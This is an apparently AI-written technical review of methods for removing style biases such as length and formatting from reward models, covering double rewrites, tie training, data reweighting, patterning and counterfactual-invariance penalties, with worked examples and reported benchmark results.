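Kim and colleagues' filter is unlikely to catch such problems. They trained a classifier on the rewrites, labelling every length-divergent rewrite as keeping the meaning and every content-divergent one as changing it, then filtered the same rewrites with it. It discarded about 1% or less of each kind. A classifier trained this way can detect a rewrite that differs from the others, but not a fault that most of them share.

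Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address the same problem in measurement. In their example, they planted typos in film reviews, but only in those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to switch each review's first letter from vowel to consonant, or the reverse, and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. For one review, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a penalty for starting with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter made no difference.

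The correction is the double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues used in their bias test, which compares the two rewritten versions so that the rewriter's habits largely cancel. For a response y that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

where R is the reward and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without and with the feature. Across the film reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers planted, while the estimate from a single rewrite grew steadily more wrong.

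Reber and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions, and they must add to the reward independently of the feature. The first condition is doubtful for length, since lengthening tends to add details and shortening tends to drop them. A second rewrite cancels the rewriter's polish but not this difference. Results from He and colleagues suggest a similar asymmetry for other features. When they asked a model to make an edit without further guidance, a judge model rated the quality of the edits at 9.4 out of 10 for adding a property and 8.0 for removing one. Locating the relevant phrases first raised the removal score to 9.3.

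Using the correction, Reber and colleagues re-examined a reward model designed to fix several biases in an older one, including length. They found that it had improved less on length than the uncorrected comparison suggested, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

None of the training methods described here builds its pairs with the double rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues, like He and colleagues, pair an untouched chosen response with a rejected response that GPT-4o has rewritten once. This gives the reward model a new shortcut, because any trace of GPT-4o's editing now predicts the label. Rewriting the chosen response too, to add the feature and then take it out, would remove most of that signal. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

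DynaCF avoids the new shortcut because its edits never appear as labelled examples, though a bad edit can still give a pair the wrong weight. Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried adding the edited pairs to the loss as ordinary training examples. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 72.6% when those pairs made up a small share of the loss, and to 71.8% when they made up a larger share. The differences are small, and both versions still beat the uncorrected model's 69.0%. DynaCF's edits neutralise the chosen response instead of embellishing the rejected one, so the result doesn't directly apply to the other methods.

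## What do pairs labelled as ties add?

A counterfactual pair with a fixed winner keeps pushing the reward model to penalise the edited feature, even after the original bias has gone. A tie pushes the model only until both responses get the same reward. Suppose one hotel description reads "Excellent service, prime location" and a second adds a list of amenities that makes it no more useful. The developer adds the two to the preference data as an ordinary pair and picks the winner with a coin flip. Moya and colleagues call this tie training, and it leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

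The random labels might look like pure noise, but they have a predictable effect. If the model scores the longer description higher by m, the loss averaged over both possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69. At m = 1 the loss is 0.31 if the coin favours the longer description and 1.31 if it doesn't, which averages 0.81. A wrong prediction raises the loss by more than a right one lowers it, so training shrinks the gap.

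The same thing happens in the two-feature example with quality and length. A tie's feature difference is (0, δ) under one label and (0, −δ) under the other, so ties add nothing to the average advantage μ. But each tie adds δ² to the length entry of Σ, which measures how much length varies across pairs. This increases the loss's curvature in the length direction and pulls the length weight towards zero. If there is one tie for every three ordinary pairs and each tie has a length gap of 3, the length variance rises from 1 to 4.

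| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary pairs and unlimited length variance from ties | 0.080 | 0 |
| Length-balanced pairs | 0.107 | −0.053 |
| Length-balanced pairs and ties | 0.085 | −0.011 |

The quality weight rises in the second row because the model no longer attributes some of the effect of quality to length. If the length advantage then changes from 0.03 to −0.03, the average score gap between better and worse responses falls by about a tenth, compared with nearly half without ties. In the last two rows, ties also shrink the penalty on length that balancing can create.

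### What the theory guarantees

Moya and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, ties don't increase the total contribution of spurious features to score gaps, measured as a mean square. They also give a simple limit on the spurious weights that remain. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the variance of each spurious feature in those pairs, and σ² its variance in the ties, the ratio of the new weights to the old is at most

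$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

In the example above the limit is 0.25, and the length weight actually falls to 0.20 of its old value.

The proof again assumes fixed features and small score gaps, and it requires tied responses to be exactly equal in quality. The simple limit also requires the spurious features to be uncorrelated with each other and to have the same variance. A further condition excludes ties that strengthen the pull towards spurious features through those features' correlations with quality. With only one spurious feature, its weight shrinks even without that condition.

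The guarantee covers the total, so the weight on an individual feature can rise. Suppose chosen responses average 0.03 higher than rejected ones on both length and lists, the two features have a covariance of 0.5, and neither is related to quality. Each feature gets a weight of 0.040. Adding ties that increase the variance of length alone by 3 cuts its weight to 0.008 but raises the weight on lists to 0.056. A developer who suspects several features of causing bias should vary all of them in the ties.

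### Do ties work in trained models?

In linear models with five quality and five spurious features, the fall in spurious weights closely followed the formula. Moya and colleagues also tried near-ties, in which quality varied slightly (a variance of 0.1, against 5 for the spurious features), and the spurious weights still fell much as predicted. Larger quality differences would be a problem because they would shrink the weight on quality too. If ties in the two-feature example added 3 to the variance of both quality and length, the weight on quality would drop to 0.018 and the weight on length to 0.013. Length would then carry 69% as much weight as quality, up from 40%.

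In the neural-network test, accuracy on the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. Ties did little when the training set was small, because most of the error then came from having too few examples.

For the hotel comparisons, Moya and colleagues made 30% of the training pairs ties. In one version, the two hotels in a tie had nearly equal value but opposite extremes of the irrelevant attributes. In another, the irrelevant attributes varied with each hotel's value and so differed little between the two hotels.

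| Training data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Irrelevant attributes track quality | No relation | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both versions used the same number of extra pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the ten-point difference in the last column. In a separate run with varying numbers of ties, the first 10% of ties added 11.4 points on the reversed test, about half of the total gain at 50%. The model still did best when the irrelevant attributes agreed with quality, so some of the bias remained.

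Developers often discard ties, and some evidence supports this for ties that arise naturally. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added near-ties to DPO training for translation and summarisation. For translation, they took the two outputs with the closest automatic quality scores and labelled the slightly higher one as the winner. Performance fell, and the trained policies stayed closer to the starting model. The experiment measured this harm but didn't test whether ties reduce reliance on spurious correlations, because the pairs had no deliberate contrast in style and the tests didn't change any spurious correlation.

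Chen and colleagues avoided the loss in performance by giving ties their own probability. In one version, based on a 1970 model by Davidson, two responses whose scores differ by d tie with probability

$$\frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, equally good responses tie half the time, and responses whose rewards differ by 2 tie 39% of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing people to choose distorts the strength of the preferences a reward model learns. Under Davidson's model with the same ν, if people choose at random whenever they see a tie, a true reward gap of 2 looks like a gap of 1.

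Chen and colleagues' analysis also implies that ties affect DPO and a separate reward model differently. For a tied pair, the ideal DPO policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for the two responses, so if that model already favours long answers, a tie preserves the bias. In a reward model, a tie pushes the two scores together regardless of which response the starting language model favoured.

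### Ties from other prompts

Tie training needs pairs of equal quality, which are hard to make when the developer doesn't know which features are spurious. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, get around this by borrowing responses from other prompts. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own chosen and rejected responses and four responses written for other prompts. They then label pairs by three rules:

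- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one was, it wins. Liu, Xiong and colleagues call these pairs non-contextual.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie, which they call neutral.

Each original pair can yield eight non-contextual pairs and six neutral ones. If chosen responses often contain bold text, the non-contextual pairs put bold text among the losers too, because a response that won under its own prompt loses under other prompts. Some neutral pairs put a chosen response and its original rival under an unrelated prompt. A model that favours bold text would still prefer the chosen response, and the tie label corrects this. Neither kind of pair requires the developer to identify bold text as a problem.

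The reward model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Its target for a neutral pair is 50%, which gives the same average loss as Moya and colleagues' coin flip. With Gemma-2-9b-it, the model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, and a policy trained with its labels did better on chat benchmarks. Cross-prompt pairs were also effective in the experiments of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also includes tie-labelled pairs that differ mainly in spurious features.

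Liu, Xiong and colleagues present a proof that their data removes the causal link from surface features to the preference label. But the proof concerns the labels on the added pairs, and the original pairs remain in the training set with their bias. A network could learn to prefer bold text only when both responses fit the prompt. That rule would fit the labels on every added pair and leave the bias intact on relevant responses, which are most of what a policy writes. The RewardBench gain is evidence of better overall judgement, but it doesn't rule this out.

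Moya and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover neutral pairs either. Responses to two different prompts usually differ in content as well as style, so the tie also affects the quality weights.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to pick the most useful ties from a larger pool. They first train on ordinary pairs alone, then estimate how much each tie would reduce E, the average squared contribution of spurious features to the score gap. For tie j, the predicted reduction is

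$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

Here N is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the model's score gap on the tie, and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features. The tanh factor is the strength of the push, which is zero when the gap is zero. The last factor measures whether the push goes in a useful direction. It combines the direction of change in the spurious weights that raises E fastest with $K_s$, which measures how strongly the ordinary pairs hold those weights in place. This factor can have the wrong sign, and then the tie makes the bias worse.

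In a linear model, the formula predicted the effect of adding a single tie with a relative error of 4.2%. For a language model, estimating $K_s$ takes a lot of computation, and computing E requires knowing the spurious features. The score gap takes only one run of the model on each response. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that if the differences in the ties follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in ordinary pairs, the expected reduction is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$. Under this condition, a tie with a gap of 2 gives about 12 times the expected reduction of one with a gap of 0.5, so the developer can choose the ties with the largest absolute gaps.

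They tested this on simulated data, on a version of the hotel task, and on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to which they had added blue diamond emojis. During training the safe reply usually had more emojis, and each tie paired a safe reply with a copy without emojis. The table shows how many randomly chosen ties it took to match the selected ones on tests with the spurious correlation reversed. It also shows accuracy on data like the training data, with no ties and with the whole pool added.

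| Setting | Ties chosen by score gap | Random ties for similar accuracy | Accuracy on familiar data, no ties → all ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | About 300 | 86.0% → 84.2% |
| Neural network | 500 | More than 1,500 | 83.7% → 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 300 | More than 750 | 97.8% → 97.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 | More than 750 | 96.1% → 92.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 500 | More than 1,000 | 96.1% → 97.6% |
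| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 500 | More than 750 | 95.6% → 93.3% |

The Qwen results come from a single run, and accuracy on hotels fell from 55.7% with 300 selected ties to 46.0% with 400. Ranking by score gap did about as well as the full formula in most settings and better on emojis with Llama. Accuracy on familiar data dropped most for emojis, where the emoji count was a useful clue during training.

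Accuracy on a reversed test can also rise because the model has learned the opposite bias, so the researchers tested on pairs where the spurious features carried no information. On the hotel data, Llama reached 92.9% accuracy on this test with 500 selected ties and 85.7% with 500 random ones.

The savings are smaller than they look if the developer doesn't already have a trained model. Scoring the pool required a complete first run on 5,000 ordinary pairs, and the method then trained a new model from scratch. Continuing from the first model, with the same amount of further training, worked better than starting from scratch when there were few ties but worse when there were many. With all 2,000 hotel ties, the continued model reached 80.2% on the reversed test, compared with 95.3% for the model trained from scratch.

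### Who decides that two responses are equal?

In these hotel and emoji tests, the researchers knew which attributes were irrelevant because they had made the data. In practice, a person or a model has to judge whether two responses are equally good, so the ties may inherit the judge's mistakes. A judge that favors long answers will tend to rate a long answer as equal to a better short one, and training on that tie preserves the bias toward length.

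In the two-feature example, suppose the judge counts one unit of length as worth a quarter of a unit of quality. Ties chosen by this judge, with the same length gaps as before, give weights of 0.071 on quality and 0.019 on length. Length now carries 27% as much weight as quality, down from the original 40% and close to the judge's 25%. Ties from a judge who valued a unit of length at 0.6 units of quality would raise the ratio to 57%, making the length bias worse.

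Ties can still help if the judge is more careful than the people who labelled the ordinary pairs. A quick reader may choose the answer that looks good, while a careful one checks the facts and finds the two answers equally accurate. Ties from the careful reader reduce the weight on features that impress only the quick one, though they can't correct errors that both readers make. With random labels, the judge also doesn't have to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers, a choice that style could easily sway.

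This reply is plausible but untested on natural preference data. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that developers must estimate equality from noisy feedback or imperfect reward models, and that nobody has worked out how much error the method can tolerate. Selecting ties by score gap could make the problem worse. A large gap on a supposed tie may mean either that the reward model is biased or that the responses were never equal, so the pairs that look most useful need the most careful checking.

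## Can reweighting the existing preference data remove a bias?

A developer can change how much each existing preference pair counts instead of adding counterfactual pairs or ties. The simplest version balances the data by length, so that the longer response wins half the time. Singhal and colleagues did this by discarding pairs within groups of similar length difference. A developer can also keep every pair and multiply its loss by an importance weight, which is half the number of pairs in its group divided by the number in that group with the same outcome (longer response won or shorter response won). The table shows these weights for 1,000 invented pairs.

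| Difference in length | Chosen is longer | Chosen is shorter | Weight if longer | Weight if shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 tokens | 260 | 240 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 51 to 100 tokens | 180 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Over 100 tokens | 160 | 40 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

After weighting, the pairs with a longer chosen response count for 500 in total, and so do the others. Discarding pairs instead would leave only 800. But weighting makes the 40 pairs at the bottom right count for 100, so any labelling mistakes among them also count two and a half times as much.

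### What balancing leaves behind

Balancing lowered the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward models and had inconsistent effects on policies. On Stack Exchange data, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary one, and language-model judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues also tried training on roughly the half of the data where an earlier model was least confident. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.72 to 0.67 and reduced accuracy by almost three points.

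Balancing also doesn't remove correlation leakage, which is why it produced a penalty on length in the two-feature example. To avoid the penalty, chosen responses have to keep some length advantage. A developer can't calculate the right advantage for real data because it depends on how quality varies, which nobody observes directly. Fein and colleagues cite an earlier finding that techniques for separating length from quality often overcorrect and harm later results.

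Balancing corrects only the features the developer lists, and balancing several at once splits the data into groups too small to weight reliably. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) corrects for length both by length-balanced sampling and by adding a loss term proportional to the length difference.

### Swapping labels to cancel style

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to cancel differences in style as a whole. They trained a language model on new documents, then used DPO to improve its answers to questions about them. In each pair, the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected response was the model's own, which differed in format, wordiness and phrasing. On one benchmark, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so ordinary DPO would penalise correct answers for their style.

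A judge model first decides whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. Let p be the share of pairs in which it is. These pairs keep their labels and a weight of 1. In the remaining pairs, which differ only in style, the researchers swap the labels and set the weight to

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose two of five pairs contain a factual error, so p is 0.4 and w is 2/3. Each pair's push towards the reference answers' style counts as 1.

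| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Push towards correct facts | Push towards the reference style |
|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 2 | 5 |
| Discard | 2 | 2 |
| Label at random, as in tie training | 2 | 2 on average |
| Swap labels, with weight 2/3 | 2 | 0 |

Discarding the style-only pairs isn't enough because the pairs with factual errors also differ in style. The swapped pairs offset this by pushing the reward model's style preference equally in the opposite direction.

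The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, for the average over the whole dataset, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. A constant style difference is a reasonable approximation when one source wrote all the chosen answers and one model wrote all the rejected ones, but it is much less plausible for ordinary preference data. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that zeroing the average doesn't remove leakage, so their method relies on limiting the amount of training.

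On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model scored 56.2% before DPO. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% in its best configuration and the label-swapping version reached 59.2%, each at its best checkpoint. Correcting only for length gave 57.3%. On a test of facts that change over time, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 73.8% with ordinary DPO and rose to 98.2% with swapping. These results support the idea that swapping protects correct answers from a style penalty. They don't measure how much style bias remains, and the researchers didn't train a separate reward model.

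Swapping labels can also do harm. The reference answers all ended the same way, so the swapped pairs trained the model not to end its answers. Early versions repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end-of-text marker out of the loss.

### Patterning: weights from measured effects

Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning, which chooses the weight of each training pair by estimating how that pair affects the model's performance on a benchmark. They began with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 preference pairs. They then sampled many slightly different versions of it by continuing training with added noise and a pull back towards the original parameters.

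For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of split i to training pair j is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair, L the average training loss, and the covariance is taken across the sampled versions. Suppose three versions have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a pair and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on Hard, with the same average training loss. The susceptibility is −0.013. Versions that fit this pair better also do better on Hard, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. A result from statistical physics makes this precise: the covariance gives the rate at which the expected loss on the split changes as the pair gains weight. The researchers therefore don't need to retrain the model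 once per pair.

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with three rows and 74,508 columns. Wang and colleagues then choose a target d, the change they want in each split's loss, and look for changes in weight s that satisfy χs = d. With three equations and 74,508 unknowns there are many solutions, so they take the smallest, using the pseudo-inverse:

$$s = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 + \alpha s_j$$

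The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The calculation below uses three invented pairs, two splits, α = 1, and targets of +1 for the Easy loss and −1 for the Hard loss.

| Training pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |

Pair A moves both losses in the desired direction and gains weight. Pair B helps on both splits, but its weight stays the same even though it may be the most useful pair for judging content. This is because the target rewards a smaller gap between the splits, which isn't the same as better judgement.

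The real target was +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. This target gave 5.3% of pairs a negative weight. The researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, used the absolute value of the weight, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. The theory holds for small changes, and these changes weren't small, so it gives the direction of the correction but α has to be tuned.

### Results on the 9B reward model

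Wang and colleagues also tried a milder setting (+4, −1, −2, with α cut from 250 to 100) and a version with fifteen targets, one for each split in each of five prompt categories. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| | Uncorrected | Three targets | Three targets, milder | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
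| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 73.1% |

With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points on RM-Bench and by 1.4 on RewardBench 2. The model depends less on style but isn't better at recognising the right answer. The milder setting looks like the better tradeoff, with a gain of 9.2 points on Hard and almost no change on RewardBench 2. With fifteen targets, the RM-Bench average rose by 1.7 points but RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3.

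The average across the three targets hides large differences. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so the style gap nearly disappeared. On code, Hard accuracy stayed at about 29%.

The three-target weights mostly act against length. They fall as the chosen response gets longer relative to the rejected one (a correlation of −0.23), and their links with lists and headings nearly vanish among pairs of similar length. But reweighting by length alone at a matched strength didn't reproduce the result. Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, Hard rose to 72.0%, and RewardBench 2 dropped by 9.4 points. The length rule wasn't tuned, so a gentler one might do better.

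### A safety side effect

RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, for which a reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. With three targets, Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs with the same structure, in which the chosen response was a helpful answer at least twice as long as the rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had swapped labels, which trained the model to prefer the refusal. Other pairs with a similar length difference had an average weight of 0.56, so length explains about 60% of the drop.

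To test the explanation, the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on the alarming questions rose to 83.0%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. The gain on Hard remained, at 14.6 points, as did the loss on RewardBench 2. The fifteen-target version largely avoided the problem, with a drop of only 1.7 points, but it swapped the labels of 18.1% of all pairs.

One advantage of reweighting is that researchers can trace a failure to particular examples. Here, though, the benchmark already had a category that exposed the failure. A side effect on prompts that neither benchmark covers would have gone unnoticed.

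### Are the test pairs also the target?

The same RM-Bench pairs define the target and measure the result. The model never trains on these pairs, but the researchers chose the data weights for their effect on them, and picked the target and α after comparing RM-Bench scores. The 14.2-point gain therefore shows that patterning can move a benchmark in a specified direction, but it probably overstates the gain on new pairs with the same mismatch between style and quality. A cleaner test would compute the susceptibilities from half the prompts and measure accuracy on the other half.

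RewardBench 2 shares no prompts with RM-Bench, but it measures general judgement instead of style bias, and the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. So there is no independent measurement of how much the bias fell.

Wang and colleagues quote results for another method, SteerRM, that suggest how much using benchmark data can matter. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model. On one Llama-based model, it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points when its developers identified the features from separate examples, and by 13.2 points when they used RM-Bench samples. Patterning may be less able to fit individual test questions, because the three-target version uses only three averages over 1,327 prompts, but how much it gains from using the benchmark is unknown.

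### Reusing the weights on other models

Sampling the versions and computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the method would be much more practical if one set of data weights worked for several models. Wang and colleagues trained three other reward models with the data weights from Gemma 2 9B.

| Reward model | Hard accuracy | Change on Easy (points) | Change on RewardBench 2 (points) |
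|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% → 57.6% | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% → 57.9% | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% → 49.4% | −2.1 | −0.6 |

The weights transferred well to the other Gemma models but had little effect on Llama. They reflect how these pairs affect Gemma models, and only partly reflect a general property of the data. These tests use the same RM-Bench pairs, so the overlap between target and test remains.

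### Curating millions of pairs instead

Selecting data is reweighting it with weights of 1 or 0, and at a large enough scale it has produced much better results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people verified labels under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code for programming questions. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already judged. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, found pairs like those it got wrong, and added labels for them. This produced about a million pairs. The second stage was automatic and kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data and also with either the language-model judges or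 the best reward model from the first stage.

The final models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with no correction for style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 75.3% |
| Curated data, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Curated data, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 84.1% |
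| Curated data plus relabelled discards, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 86.5% |

Accuracy rose on Hard and Normal without falling on Easy, as we would expect if the model had become better at judging content, whereas patterning mostly raised accuracy on one split while lowering it on another. The last row adds pairs from the discarded pool with their labels swapped. The researchers didn't check those pairs in detail, and they caution that not every discarded label was wrong.

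More data alone doesn't explain the gains. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The annotation procedure also mattered. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while labels from those who followed the full protocol with outside tools added 3.2.

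It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from less style bias, because the curation didn't target style and the comparisons with earlier models change the data, the network and its size all at once. The two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 26 million pairs differ by 16 points on Hard, so the choice of network matters a great deal. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 tokens with any benchmark prompt, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the questions.

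A high Hard score also doesn't rule out other biases. Fein and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B model in the third row penalises wordy but correct maths answers. Curation on this scale is also expensive and still depends on careful human labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that fully automatic curation didn't give satisfactory results.

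## How can a training objective make rewards invariant to style?

A developer can add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss that grows as scores depend more on style, instead of changing the data with counterfactual pairs, ties or weights. Most such penalties start from the definition of counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). That paper is about text classifiers, where a typical fault is a sentiment score that changes with the gender of a sentence's subject.

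### What invariance requires

Let Z be the spurious feature, such as length, and let T be a prompt with its response. T(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A preference dataset contains only one of these versions. If an answer is 300 words long, the dataset doesn't include the 100-word answer that the same writer would have given instead, so it can't show whether the two scores would be equal. A counterfactual pair includes a guess at the missing version. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the patterning researchers) avoids such guesses because it is very hard to halve a response's length and change nothing else.

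Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that is observable in ordinary data. An invariant score depends only on the parts of the text that Z doesn't influence. If those parts are statistically independent of Z, so is the score, and long and short responses should have the same distribution of scores. This is the unconditional condition. In some datasets, the distributions match only among responses with the same label. The conditional condition is that scores should have the same distribution for long and short chosen responses, and likewise for long and short rejected ones.

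### Which condition fits which data

The right condition depends on how the feature and the label came to be related. Veitch and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The text causes the label, and something else, such as a hidden common cause, links the feature to the label. The unconditional condition follows.
- The text causes the label, and the link arises only from the way someone selected the data. The conditional condition follows, provided that the feature itself has no effect on the label.
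- The label causes the text. The conditional condition follows.

Two invented datasets show why this matters. In the first, good and bad answers are equally likely to be long, and careless raters approve any answer that is good or long. In the second, a writer tries to write either a good or a bad answer, and 80% of the good ones but 20% of the bad ones turn out long. The ideal score is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, whatever its length. The table shows the average ideal score.

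| Dataset | All long | All short | Approved (or good) and long | Approved (or good) and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge the text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Writer starts from the label | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first dataset, the ideal score meets only the unconditional condition, because a short answer is approved only if it is good. In the second, it meets only the conditional one. A penalty based on the wrong condition therefore penalizes the ideal model. On synthetic data of the second kind, Veitch and colleagues found that the conditional penalty made a classifier more invariant. The unconditional penalty also did so when it was strong enough, but it reduced accuracy.

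Most preference data resembles the first dataset, since people read responses and then choose between them. RLCD resembles the second, because a language model was instructed to write a better reply and a worse one.

Fairness researchers call these two conditions demographic parity and equalized odds. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds them to reward-model training as constraints on averages across demographic groups. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other. In a test on US survey data about employment, the unconditional constraint cut the unconditional gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 but left the conditional gap at 0.111, compared with 0.112 without the constraint.

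### A penalty on mismatched scores

Wang and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss. They sort responses into M bins by the value of the spurious feature, for example by length, and penalise differences between the bins' score distributions:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. For a kernel k, which gives the similarity of two scores, its square is

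$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where a and a′ come from one bin and b and b′ from the other. In words, it is twice the gap between the average similarity within the bins and the average similarity between them.

Suppose the short bin has scores of 0 and 1, the long bin has scores of 1 and 2, and the kernel is $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. The average similarity is 0.80 within each bin and 0.59 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.43. If the model drops its one-point bonus for length, both bins have the same scores and the penalty is zero. MMD also detects differences that comparing averages would miss. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in one bin and 0 and 1 in the other have the same mean, but their squared MMD is 0.04.

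The unconditional version pools all responses, while the conditional version applies the penalty to chosen and rejected responses separately. In both versions, the number of bins is a compromise. Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length. With 30 bins, a batch of 128 pairs averages eight or nine responses per bin, or about four in the conditional version, so the estimated distributions are rough. With few bins, the penalty misses any preference for length within a bin.

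### What the causal reward models achieved

Only the length experiment tests the reward models directly. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them by score, and averaged the length at each rank. As λ rose, shorter responses moved up the ranking. This shows that the penalty changes how the reward model scores length, but without quality labels we can't tell whether it reduced the bias towards long answers or created a new bias towards short ones. The other results come from policies trained with PPO on each reward model, so they are indirect evidence about the scores.

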